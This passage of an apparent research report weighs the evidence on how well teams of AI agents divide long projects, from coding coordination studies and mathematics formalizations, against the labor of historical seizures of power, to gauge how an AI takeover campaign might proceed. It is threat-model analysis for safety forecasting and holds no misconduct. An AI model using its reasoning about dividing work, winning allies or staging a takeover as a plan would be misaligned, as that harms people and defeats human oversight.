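*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared more ways of dividing the work and used a stronger model. Each test consists of two changes to the same program. In the conflicting pairs, both changes affect the same piece of code. For example, one might make a list ignore capitalization when sorting, while the other makes it sort in reverse. In the complementary pairs, the changes affect different pieces of code that have to fit together. The table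 shows the results for Claude Opus 4.8, with token use on the conflicting pairs in the last column.

| Who makes the changes | Conflicting pairs | Complementary pairs | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent makes both | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| One agent plans, two subagents write | 58% | 77% | 1.58 |
| Second agent starts when the first has finished | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
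| Two agents at once, with agreed points for exchanging messages | 22% | 71% | 1.63 |

Working in turn lowered the success rate only slightly, but working at the same time lowered it drastically when the changes conflicted. In 58% of the failures on conflicting pairs of changes, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no way of combining the two agents' code passed both sets. Giving the agents the tests in advance raised the single agent's success rate to 98%, but raised that of the two unaware agents to only 38%. So a group of agents that checks every piece still has to check whether the pieces work together.

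Mediratta and colleagues designed the experiment around separate developers who give their agents unrelated requests. An AI campaign would more likely have a planner that knows about all the pieces, as in the second row. With such a planner, Opus 4.8 lost only 4 to 9 percentage points. Weaker open models lost more, falling from 60% to 46% on conflicting pairs and from 72% to 59% on complementary ones, although they used fewer tokens than a single agent.

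Messages helped less than one might expect. Agents often discussed the right things but read the messages too late. Sometimes they agreed on a correct design and still failed, because each left it to the other to combine their work, or because small differences in style made the two versions clash. When each agent also received the other's full instructions, success rose sharply to 56% and 83%, nearly as high as for a single agent, but at 2.7 times the tokens on conflicting pairs. This supports Cognition's view that missing context was the main problem. Large groups would need a lot of tokens to share context this way, though, because each agent would have to read the instructions of every other agent whose work might affect its own.

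More context didn't always help. The second agent overwrote the first agent's changes in 30% of handovers when it could see a history of them, compared with 15% when it couldn't. Agents that saw the history often took the earlier code to be someone's failed attempt at the task they had been given and replaced it, while agents without the history sometimes took it to be an ordinary part of the program and built on it.

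Other studies from 2026 found similar problems. *CooperBench* (Khatua and Zhu, 2026) tested agents on more than 600 coding tasks. Pairs of agents that could message each other had a success rate 30% lower on average than a single agent doing both jobs. In *AgentRoom* (2026), uncoordinated agents working on a program at the same time did worse than one agent with the same computing budget. They improved when they claimed files before editing them, announced their progress and looked up what the others were doing.

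Larger teams soon stopped being worthwhile. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance rose and then fell as teams grew, and traced the decline to coordination rather than to the length of the text agents had to handle. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. The first study tested at most eight agents in a simple arrangement, so it doesn't show what a well-designed hierarchy of thousands could do.

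### How people and agents compare at a handover

People and AI agents both had trouble using work they hadn't done themselves. In Ought's relay, dozens of players in a row failed to find a faulty line of code, and in Mediratta and colleagues' tests, agents replaced correct lines. In each case, the worker could see the code but didn't know why it was there. People and agents also created unnecessary work when nobody had divided the job properly. The freelancers kept busy while they waited, and the Minecraft agents researched a recipe that one agent could have looked up in a single step. Both groups did better when somebody had written down who was responsible for what.

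AI agents seem to need much less effort than people to catch up on work handed to them. One handover between two copies of Opus 4.8 used 18% more tokens than a single agent on conflicting pairs and slightly lowered the success rate, while the programmers' ten-minute relay barely worked. This fits Greenblatt's claim that AIs are unusually good at understanding a situation from a written account. But the comparison is unfair to the programmers, who had to stop after ten minutes wherever they were, while the first agent finished its own job before handing over. A fair comparison would interrupt agents halfway through a job and test whether their successors could continue from the notes.

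People were better than agents at changing how they worked together. The flash organizations ran for six weeks with a median of four changes a day each, and their members moved between roles as problems came up. When Mediratta and colleagues gave two copies of Opus 4.8 a second turn each, the copies' success rates hardly changed, but their token use rose from 1.18 to 1.88 times the single agent's on conflicting pairs and from 1.12 to 1.49 times on complementary ones. The freelancers also learned about their projects as they worked, which made them more useful for the next task. An agent that starts from scratch each time gets that benefit only if its scaffold saves the right information.

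### From an afternoon to a month

All of the comparisons between one agent and a team used tasks short enough for one agent to attempt from beginning to end. On such tasks, a team has to make up for the extra effort of dividing the work. A single agent is much less likely to succeed at a month-long project, since by METR's curve an agent usually fails at tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon. On a project that long, a team could do far better even if it wasted half its effort.

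The extra labor of dividing the work may also matter less on longer projects. If two agents spend a total of two hours agreeing on how their parts will fit together, they double the labor of a two-hour job but add only 1% to a 200-hour one. The short tests therefore probably overestimate how much dividing the work would add to a long project.

These experiments may also miss problems that take weeks to appear, such as an early agreement that turns out to be wrong after dozens of agents have relied on it. Losses from repeated handovers could also add up. On conflicting pairs, one handover reduced Opus 4.8's success rate from 62% to 54%, a relative loss of about 13%. If every handover had the same effect and nobody repaired the damage, ten in a row would reduce the chance of success by about three-quarters. But good tests raised a single agent's success rate from 62% to 98%, so agents that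 tested the work at every handover might lose very little. Mediratta and colleagues didn't give tests to agents that worked in turn, and their chains had at most four turns, so their results fit either outcome.

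## How large a project have teams of AI agents finished?

AI companies and researchers have given agents projects that would take people months or years. These projects had no comparison groups, and companies may publish only the ones that go well. But the projects are far larger than anything in the controlled tests, and most produced something outsiders can check.

If agents divided a project, either in parallel or in a relay, finishing it is evidence that short pieces of work can add up to a long one. If one agent did everything in a single long run, the project shows only that this agent could handle a long task.

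### Rebuilding a program in one long run

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI built with METR, tests whether an AI can rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The AI can run the original, read the documentation and try sample tests. A program counts as rebuilt only if the new version gives exactly the same output on every test, including the third or so that the AI doesn't see in advance. The 25 programs range from small command-line utilities to interpreters, which run other programs.

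One of them is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 did it in 14 hours for $251, or between 40 cents and about $3 per hour of human work. The best versions passed all but one of the 2,001 tests, failing on a rarely used command for handling dates. That counts as a failure under the benchmark's strict rule, but Epoch AI considers it near-perfect.

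The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported success rates at rebuilding programs of 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All three now have stronger successors. Every model reliably rebuilt the small programs and none rebuilt any of the largest, although failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. One attempt at a large program failed after running for 19 days without human help and costing $2,600.

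The original programs are open source, so the models had probably seen some of the code in training. But they rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed to rebuild some they seemed to have memorized. So memorization probably doesn't explain most of the results, though it may have raised the scores.

MirrorCode is weak evidence about divided labor, because each attempt is a single long run by one agent. The run somewhat resembles a relay, since the scaffold condenses the record of earlier work whenever it gets too long for the model, and the agent continues from the shorter version. This suggests that an agent can complete weeks of human work without keeping all the details in context, but the same agent always wrote the earlier code, and its scaffold determines when to condense the record.

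### Sixteen agents write a compiler

A project from February 2026 comes much closer to a real relay. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. The goal was a compiler able to build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

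Each agent started its session with no memory of the project. It read the notes that earlier agents had left and chose a task, usually the next most obvious problem. It claimed the task by adding a text file to a shared folder, so that no other agent would start on it. When it finished, it merged its code with everyone else's and removed the file, and a new session began. The agents had no manager and could not message each other.

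The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. If all 16 agents ran day and night, the average session lasted under three hours. The agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build Linux for three families of processors and passes 99% of most of the standard test suites. Carlini doesn't estimate how long a person would have needed. If the work grows in proportion to the lines of code, Epoch AI's range for gotree implies that a person would have needed roughly three months to two years. However, the number of lines is a poor measure of work, especially for agents that often write the same thing twice.

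METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so agents with a horizon of a day or two at most appear to have finished a project of months, mostly in sessions of a few hours. This is probably the best evidence so far that limited agents can complete a long project through short pieces of work, though it would be stronger if Carlini had not intervened.

Most of Carlini's own effort went into the tests. Toward the end, the agents kept breaking old features when they added new ones, so Carlini built a system that stopped them from submitting code that failed earlier tests. A bigger problem came when the agents reached the Linux kernel. Until then, they had been fixing hundreds of separate failing tests or compiling different small programs. The kernel was one huge task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, and 16 agents achieved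 no more than one would have.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an existing, working compiler. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault had to involve the files in that selection. Each agent could look for different bugs in a different selection of files. This divided a task that had seemed indivisible, but a person had to think of the method, and it relied on a finished compiler for comparison.

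Carlini says the compiler also has serious faults. The programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's do with all optimizations switched off. Its own source code is well below the standard of an expert programmer, and it can't yet replace a real compiler. On one type of processor, Linux needs a small piece of startup code that fits within 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produces a version of over 60 kilobytes, so it uses GCC for that part. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults and mostly failed, because new features and repairs kept breaking existing features. The commenter on Greenblatt's post expected this kind of weakness from a crowd of workers who each know little about the whole. The agents did well at making programs run correctly, which the tests measured, but worse at efficiency and tidy design, which depend on many parts at once.

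### How a proof checker joins separate pieces

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents finished formalizing Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Formalizing a proof means writing out every step, including the obvious ones that mathematicians usually leave to the reader, in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check it. Wiles's proof is 129 pages long and relies on a great deal of earlier mathematics that nobody had formalized. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community effort to formalize the proof, and according to Anthropic, people expected the work to take years. The agents proved about 30,000 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of Lean.

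The mathematics was not new, and TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* points out that verification is easier than discovery. But the project is a very informative example of divided labor, because Lean removes much of the work usually needed to fit pieces together.

Suppose an agent has to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The usual proof uses the fact that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. The agent can state that fact, mark it as unproved, and finish its own proof. A second agent, which may not know what the fact is for, then proves it. If Lean accepts both proofs, they fit together, and neither agent has to read or trust the other's work.

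This also shortens the serial depth. In Lean, a proof can use a theorem as soon as someone has written its statement, before anyone has proved it. Once the agents have agreed on all the statements, they can work on all the proofs at once, and the remaining depth is only the time the longest proof takes.

If a statement is false, nobody can prove it, and every proof that relied on it has to change. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. Agents also corrected each other's plans. On the fourth day, one noticed that a step another had labeled as taking days depended on a theorem the project had rated as taking months.

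### Who held the plan for Fermat?

Lean can check whether pieces fit together, but it can't determine which pieces a project needs. Several of Anthropic's early attempts failed for this reason. The agents had some success at first, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Code from the failed attempts makes up only about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate.

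The attempt that worked used Prove2Me, a platform from a research group at Columbia University's DAPLab. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and other agents could look up which statements still needed a proof. Each statement also had a plain-language description so that agents could find and reuse earlier results. The platform stored the whole plan, so no agent had to remember it.

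People at Anthropic sometimes told the agents what to work on first, but wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line goal. The agents did build on a great deal of other human work, following a published version of Wiles's argument and adapting 106 files from two earlier formalization projects. Lean checked the result, as did two independent programs, one of which confirmed that the agents had proved the right theorem. A strangely defined concept along the way wouldn't have mattered, as long as the final statement was correct and the proof derived it from the basic axioms.

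The agents were much worse at estimating how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that an important theorem would take another one to three weeks. That afternoon they lowered the estimate to between a few days and a week, and they finished the theorem that evening.

In November, Anthropic tried again with a newer model and 1,000 agents, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) explains that one agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. They shared a general-purpose database, where they claimed tasks and left notes, and a code repository, where a program checked their submissions. The only messages from outside were 19 automatic reminders of how much time was left. The team finished in 28.7 hours. It used a third as many output tokens as the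 first run, and its proof was a seventh as long. At $40 per million output tokens, the price given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the team's roughly 2 billion output tokens would cost about $80,000, plus the cost of the text the agents read.

The second run was about nine times as fast as the first, with perhaps 10 to 40 times as many agents. The speedup can't be attributed to the added agents, because the second run also had a better model and a head start. Anthropic gave the team 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the first run had already proved, the definitions it would need, and a list of 60 statements to prove, ending with the theorem itself. There were almost 17 agents per statement, so the team still had to divide the work much further, and it evidently did this well. But much of the planning was done before the team began, because the list settled the proof's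 route and main interfaces.

### Fifteen thousand pages of group theory

The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof over several decades, in more than 500 articles and roughly 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, the company Axiom reports that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, formalized the proof in 24 days. The formalization is 43.1 million lines of Lean, more than three times as many as the first Fermat proof.

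People were more involved than they were with Fermat. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors and shows the blueprint that Axiom gave the agents at the start, which drew on 139 papers and books and had 108 milestones. If all 31 people worked full time for the 24 days, they contributed about two person-years. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, the system divided the proof into about 380 small tasks. But the average task produced some 113,000 lines, more than Carlini's entire compiler, so the agents must have divided most of them again or spent a long time on each.

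The work also exposed errors in the published proof, which served as the project's plan. Most were trivial, such as mistakes in tables, but 34 were more serious. The worst was a false key claim in a 1986 proof. No agent could have proved that claim, because Lean doesn't accept a proof of a false statement. Axiom's system worked with two of the mathematicians behind the classification, Lyons and Solomon, and proved a new theorem that filled the gap.

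Unlike the voting system in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, Lean exposed the mistake at the step where it occurred. But the repair required new mathematics and expert help, even though the rest of the classification was sound. A project whose plan was wrong in most places would be much harder to fix.

Axiom has since formalized a second large work, a 7,500-page reference on algebraic geometry, in some 16 million lines of Lean (*The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*). So the method seems to work on more than one large body of mathematics, at least if people have already written it down.

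### Ten thousand agents look for a proof

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations that describe fluid flow can break down, which had been an open question for about 90 years. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours without being given one to follow, and a different model formalized it in Lean in another 17 hours.

noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, a software company's summary of OpenAI's account, describes how OpenAI organized the search. The official problem has four versions. OpenAI gave the two that say fluids always behave smoothly to some groups of agents, and the two that say they can break down to others. At least half of this work was bound to fail, but nobody knew which half. Other agents worked on easier questions. About 100 of them spent 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids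 without friction, and solved a version of the problem there.

OpenAI's staff saw that the Euler solution was the way to approach Navier–Stokes, so they moved more agents to that problem and gave them the solution as a starting point. They also replaced the agents' model with a better-trained version partway through. The groups didn't communicate with each other, so staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and write new instructions based on them.

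The agents therefore worked in parallel within each stage, but each stage depended on the result of the one before. If the Euler agents started with everyone else, the Navier–Stokes agents had at most 38 hours left after receiving the Euler solution. More agents at the beginning might have produced that solution sooner, but the other agents still couldn't have used it until it was finished.

Most of OpenAI's agents made rival attempts at the Navier–Stokes problem, whereas the Fermat agents assembled a known set of pieces. Nearly everything OpenAI's agents wrote went unused. They used about 130 billion output tokens, over 20 times as many as the first Fermat run. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison estimated that OpenAI's whole effort, which included other famous problems, would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that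 rate, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million. OpenAI used an unreleased model, so the real cost may be quite different.

The closest human comparison is the work of the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on related problems with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge for almost a year, making heavy use of AI. Cotra had proposed a year of this kind of work as a possible example of a task that really is a year long. The OpenAI result suggests that at least some of this work can be divided, because summaries from Codex gave thousands of agents at once what each group had learned.

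But the comparison makes the agents look better than it should, because OpenAI began after hearing a rumor that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which was a strong hint that a solution was within reach. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the result massive but notes the controversy around it. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and that the two proofs differ significantly.

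It's also unclear how capable each agent had to be. OpenAI describes the model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which can finish tasks about a working week long. Some of the agents may have had ideas that needed days of continuous work. If so, the project resembles the earlier example of an insight that takes a month, followed by many short jobs.

### What made these projects divisible

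The table compares how the agents worked and what kept their efforts together.

| Project | Agents | Elapsed time | How they worked | What held the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gotree | 1 | 14 hours | One long run | The agent and its condensed record |
| C compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | Parallel and relay | Tests, notes and Carlini's changes to the tests |
| Fermat, first run | Dozens | 11 days | Parallel pieces | A shared graph of statements |
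| Fermat, second run | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | Parallel pieces | 60 given statements, a lead agent and a database |
| Finite simple groups | Dozens | 24 days | Parallel pieces | A blueprint and Axiom's staff |
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | Parallel attempts in stages | OpenAI's staff, with summaries from Codex |

The two largest teams finished in days, so agents can work together in numbers far beyond the eight or so at which some of the controlled tests stopped showing gains. Both teams mostly avoided the overhead of every agent talking to every other. The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages, about 270 each, which is far too few for every pair to have talked. The compiler agents sent no messages and learned what the others had done from the code and the notes.

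That was possible because every project had an exact goal. A copy of gotree either gives the same output as the original or doesn't, and Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. An agent could therefore tell whether its piece was finished without asking a manager, and whoever ran the project could check the result without reading millions of messages. Much of a company's work has no such test. If agents had to negotiate a merger or win over a committee, two of them could disagree about whether a piece was finished, and no program could decide which was right.

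The goals also came from people, as did most of the ideas for getting a stuck project moving again. Carlini found how to split up the kernel, Anthropic's researchers switched to Prove2Me, and OpenAI's staff recognized the value of the Euler result. These decisions probably took very little of the total time. The second Fermat run needed no such decisions, which suggests that agents can manage a very large project once someone has laid out its main stages. It is much less clear whether they can lay out those stages for a project nobody has done before, and notice by themselves when the stages are wrong.

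None of the projects lasted longer than 24 days, the agents almost never had to wait for anything slower than a computer, and nobody was trying to stop them. When Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed, it could start again without the problem getting harder. Agents working against people might find a second attempt harder, because anyone who noticed the first could prepare for another.

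## How much labor did past seizures of power and secret large projects take?

So far, only people have finished projects that took years, needed factories or armies, and had enemies. The cases here are the building of the first atomic bombs, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran, military coups, and the Spanish conquests in the Americas. The labor ranged from a few person-years for the decisive day of a coup to about 200,000 person-years for the atomic bomb.

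### From headcount to person-years

The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the atomic bombs of the Second World War. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein 2013) takes its figures from the Army's once-secret personnel history. In late 1942, the bomb was little more than an idea on paper. Twenty-two months later, the project's workforce peaked at 125,310. Turnover was so high that the project had hired about 485,000 people by August 1945.

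Turning this into labor requires an estimate of how long people stayed. Wellerstein found that the hiring figures make sense if the project had to replace about 17% of its staff every month. At that rate, the average stay is 1/0.17, or 5.9 months, which gives

485,000 hires × 5.9 months ÷ 12 ≈ 238,000 person-years

This is a little too high, because the people still working there in August 1945 hadn't finished their stay. If there were 75,000 of them (a guess), 410,000 had left. If 17% left each month, the project used about 410,000/0.17 = 2.4 million person-months, or about 201,000 person-years.

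The monthly headcount gives a second estimate. If the staff grew steadily from zero to 125,310 over 22 months, then shrank steadily to 75,000 over the next 14, they worked 115,000 person-years in the first period and 117,000 in the second, or 232,000 in total. The total can't have been above 376,000 person-years, the amount the peak staff would have worked in three full years.

So 200,000 to 240,000 person-years is a reasonable range, though the two methods are not independent, because Wellerstein used the monthly headcount to calculate the 485,000. Turnover also varied, from 20% a month in construction at Hanford to 6.6% among the people who ran the plants at Oak Ridge. The range covers only direct employees. According to a Veterans Breakfast Club overview of the project, an even larger number of people probably contributed indirectly.

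The average stay of six months matters as much as the total. The workforce resembled the human team in the decomposed time horizon, whose members each leave after a fixed time. Some workers left sooner, since the Manhattan District's personnel history describes a program that borrowed electricians from their employers for ninety days. But an electrician arrives with years of training, and we can infer little from the average about how long the scientists and senior managers stayed. The project could keep running while replacing much of its workforce twice a year because most jobs required a trade but little knowledge of the project.

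### What the bomb had to wait for

Most of the project's labor went into building and running plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford to make enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, had at most a couple of thousand people, under 2% of the project's peak staff. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, considered the scientists' work only one of many critical parts, according to Goldberg's *Groves and the Scientists* (1995).

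Those plants also largely determined the date. In July 1943, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, warned that a bomb would need three times as much of this material as earlier estimated. It was unclear whether the plants could make enough uranium in time. Later, all the main plants had problems at the same time. One kept breaking down, another lacked a workable barrier for separating uranium, and Hanford was short of fuel for its reactors.

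Los Alamos froze the design of its uranium bomb in February 1945, six months before the attack on Hiroshima, according to Atomic Archive. On The Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2025), Wellerstein estimated that there wouldn't have been enough uranium for a second bomb of that type until mid-September, and that later ones would have been about two months apart. Even infinitely fast designers could hardly have sped up the uranium bombs, unless they had found a design that needed less uranium. They might have helped more with the plutonium bomb, because the project approved its design only in March and had to test it that summer.

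The Soviet bomb program is a rough comparison. Soviet spies had stolen American plans, and after Hiroshima Soviet scientists knew that a bomb would work. Yet Wellerstein has seen estimates that the program used about 600,000 people, slightly more than the American project did during the war. If that is right, having the design didn't save much labor, as one would expect if most of the labor went into the plants.

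Much of what the laboratory experienced as waiting in the months before August 1945 was other people's work. The Manhattan District was recruiting during a critical labor shortage, and it needed the government's highest priority for workers to build its plants on time. Labor was therefore on the critical path, but most of that labor was physical. AI agents without robots or human employees would have to wait for others to do this work, and adding thousands more agents would do little to shorten the wait.

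### Working without knowing the purpose

Groves divided the project into compartments. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers learned only what their own jobs required, could discuss them only with certain supervisors, and needed Groves's permission to travel between sites. The vast majority never knew what the project was for. The museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* reports that Bill Wilcox, an Oak Ridge worker, asked at his job interview what he would be working on and was told only that it was secret.

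The project therefore shows that hundreds of thousands of low-context workers can make something that almost none of them could describe. It's hard to tell whether compartmentalization slowed them down, because nobody built a bomb at the same time with the same resources and no secrecy. It probably slowed construction workers and plant operators very little. An operator can keep a gauge between two marks without knowing what the plant makes, as long as someone who does know chose the marks.

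The research scientists, however, rebelled against the rules that kept them from sharing information. Oppenheimer insisted on weekly meetings at Los Alamos where they could discuss their work openly, because he thought they couldn't solve the hard problems otherwise. Groves tolerated this within the laboratory site. This fits the experiments with coding agents, which did much better when they could read each other's instructions.

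Secrecy also created extra work. Wellerstein describes vetting workers as a huge job and says Oak Ridge and Hanford turned away a great many applicants. Labor law normally required public hearings in disputes over union recognition, but a hearing might have revealed what the plants were doing. The Manhattan District therefore persuaded unions to postpone or withdraw their petitions, set up its own grievance procedures and sent people to sit in on union meetings at Oak Ridge. This work took administrators' time, but there is no sign that it delayed the bomb by much.

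### Stuxnet and the cost of finding things out

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Experts generally attribute it to the United States and Israel. Baezner and Robin (2018), in *Stuxnet*, cite specialists who thought building the worm took five to ten programmers at least six months of full-time work. At six months, that is 2.5 to 5 person-years, less labor than some software projects that AI agents have already finished.

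The whole operation took much longer. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stuxnet computer virus much older than once thought*, Stuxnet was in development as early as 2005, and its operators used a version of it in November 2007. Programming alone probably doesn't account for those two years or more. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that the main expense was learning about the plant. The engineers who run such plants share much of what they know without writing it down, so the attackers needed human spies as well as hackers. They also needed nuclear engineers who understood enrichment.

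Nobody outside the project knows how much labor Stuxnet took in total. Graham Cluley's *Stuxnet*, a security blog post, discusses a claim that the worm cost a billion dollars to develop. A reader's comment on the post quotes the security researcher Costin Raiu, who estimated $20 million. If all the money went on labor, at an illustrative rate of $200,000 per person-year, the project took between 100 and 5,000 person-years, and the programmers did at most 5% of the work. Slayton estimates that the attack delayed Iran's nuclear program by less than three months.

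Stuxnet shows why a campaign shouldn't be judged by the part that most resembles an AI benchmark, which here was writing the worm. Agents that could write it in a week would still have needed to find out how the plant worked. Agents use written information unusually quickly, but much of the information about the plant was in people's heads.

### Thirteen hours, after a great deal of talking

Military coups seem to show that seizing power can take little labor. Time's *How to Seize a Country*, a review of Edward Luttwak's 1968 book on coups, says that the average coup takes about 13 hours once it has begun. In Ghana, 500 soldiers from an army of 10,000 overthrew President Kwame Nkrumah. In South Korea, 3,500 out of 600,000 soldiers put General Park Chung Hee in power. If each soldier worked for 13 hours, the coup in Ghana took 6,500 person-hours, or about three person-years, and the one in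 South Korea took about 23 person-years.

The figures are so low partly because the plotters took over a state that already had an army, a police force and a tax service, and most of their staff would keep working for whoever was in charge. The figures exclude the labor that went into creating those organizations, without which the plotters would have had little to seize.

The figures also leave out preparation. Luttwak (2016) writes in *Coup d'État* that a sudden coup requires earlier agreements among the plotters. They have to negotiate who will do what and who will get which positions afterward. Suppose 20 officers spend a quarter of their working time on this for six months. That is only 5,000 hours, or 2.5 person-years, but someone might overhear them at any point during those six months.

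Extra plotters wouldn't necessarily speed this up. An officer may refuse to commit before others have, so some conversations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Each new plotter might also inform on the others. Once the coup starts, the plotters have almost no room to correct mistakes. Time notes that an error of hours or even minutes can get them executed.

How much work a coup takes also depends on how the government has organized its forces. Luttwak describes rulers who keep several armed forces and spy services apart so that no single commander can seize power. Syria had five rival services even before its civil war. South Korea instead merged the security units of its army, navy and air force in 1977, under American pressure. Two years later, after Park's assassination, the commander of the merged organization used it to take power.

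Rulers who fear a coup discourage their services from talking to each other, and Luttwak considers this a major cause of Arab armies' defeats in war. He offers no measurements, but the claim fits what happened at Los Alamos. Separating people does the most harm when they have to respond to each other's work as it changes.

### Cortés and his allies

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, used the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s as precedents for an AI takeover. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, or 600 according to Macmillan's history textbook *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Just over two years later, he controlled Tenochtitlán, the capital of an Aztec empire of several million people.

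The 500 men did only a small part of the work. By the final assault, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. The siege lasted three months, according to Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés*. Over 28 months, an army of 500 to 1,000 Spaniards contributed roughly 1,200 to 2,300 person-years. The allies contributed 20,000 to 50,000 in the siege alone, so they did about 90% of the work or more. They also didn't know what they were working toward. The Spanish later broke their treaties and ruled their allies as well as their enemies.

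Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took the emperor hostage at their first meeting. In Kokotajlo's account, puppet rulers, rebellions and a war among the Spanish followed, and Spanish control was not complete until 1572, forty years later. An AI takeover, as defined here, requires lasting control, so the time it takes to seize a government can understate how long a takeover would take.

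Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who in 1506 helped plan the Portuguese seizure of major ports around the Indian Ocean and had carried it out by 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, which suggests about 7,000 person-years, plus the work of his local allies. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with only somewhat better technology and strategy can sometimes conquer a much larger one, even if it knows little about its opponents at first and its members are fighting each other.

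The main objection to these examples is that disease helped the conquerors. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* attributes the fall of Tenochtitlán as much to smallpox as to Spanish resources and strategy. In Peru, an epidemic and a civil war were already under way when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian and didn't study the cases in detail, replies that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had fled their capital, that it also killed Cortés's allies, and that it played no part in Afonso's success.

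The Portuguese case is fair evidence against the claim that disease explains everything, but it's a weaker precedent because holding ports is much easier than ruling an empire. In the Americas, disease probably mattered a great deal. Even if it had killed nine-tenths of the Incas, the survivors would still have vastly outnumbered 168 soldiers, but a state that loses its ruler and much of its population may lose far more than nine-tenths of its ability to organize a defense. The labor estimates therefore omit the damage done by the epidemics, which the Spanish would otherwise have had to do themselves, if they could have done it at all.

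### Labor and pace compared

The figures in this table are rough, and the totals for Stuxnet and Peru are unknown.

| Case | Labor | Calendar time | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 200,000 to 240,000 person-years | About 3 years | Building plants and making uranium and plutonium |
| Stuxnet | 2.5 to 5 person-years of programming, plus intelligence work | 2 years or more before the first known use | Probably learning how the plant worked |
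| Coup in Ghana | About 3 person-years on the day, plus preparation | About 13 hours, plus preparation | Probably agreement among the plotters |
| Cortés in Mexico | 21,000 to 52,000 person-years, mostly by allies | 28 months | Winning allies, then a siege |
| Pizarro in Peru | 168 soldiers at the start, total unknown | 40 years to full control | Putting down rebellions |

The premise that seizing power takes many person-years is true of some cases and doubtful for others. A coup can take less labor than a medium-sized software project if the organizations it needs already exist and will obey. When the total labor was large, it divided well, but the people at the center did only a small part of it. Most of the rest was construction, running machines or fighting.

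These efforts seem to have been slow mainly because they had to wait for factories, for information that only a few people had, or for other people to choose a side, not because their planners thought too slowly. AI agents could speed up parts of this, for example by negotiating with a hundred possible allies at once. But they will have to wait just as long as Cortés did for an ally who wants to see who is winning before joining.

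### Did anyone have to hold the whole plan for years?

The average Manhattan Project worker stayed for six months, but Groves controlled the project's pace and priorities from 1942 until the end of the war. Cortés led his campaign from the landing to the fall of the capital. He arrived knowing almost nothing about Mexico and learned along the way which cities hated the Aztecs and which promises he could safely break. Over two or three years, these leaders' work consisted of thousands of separate meetings, orders and decisions that might have taken an hour each. But each decision drew on what they had learned from the earlier ones.

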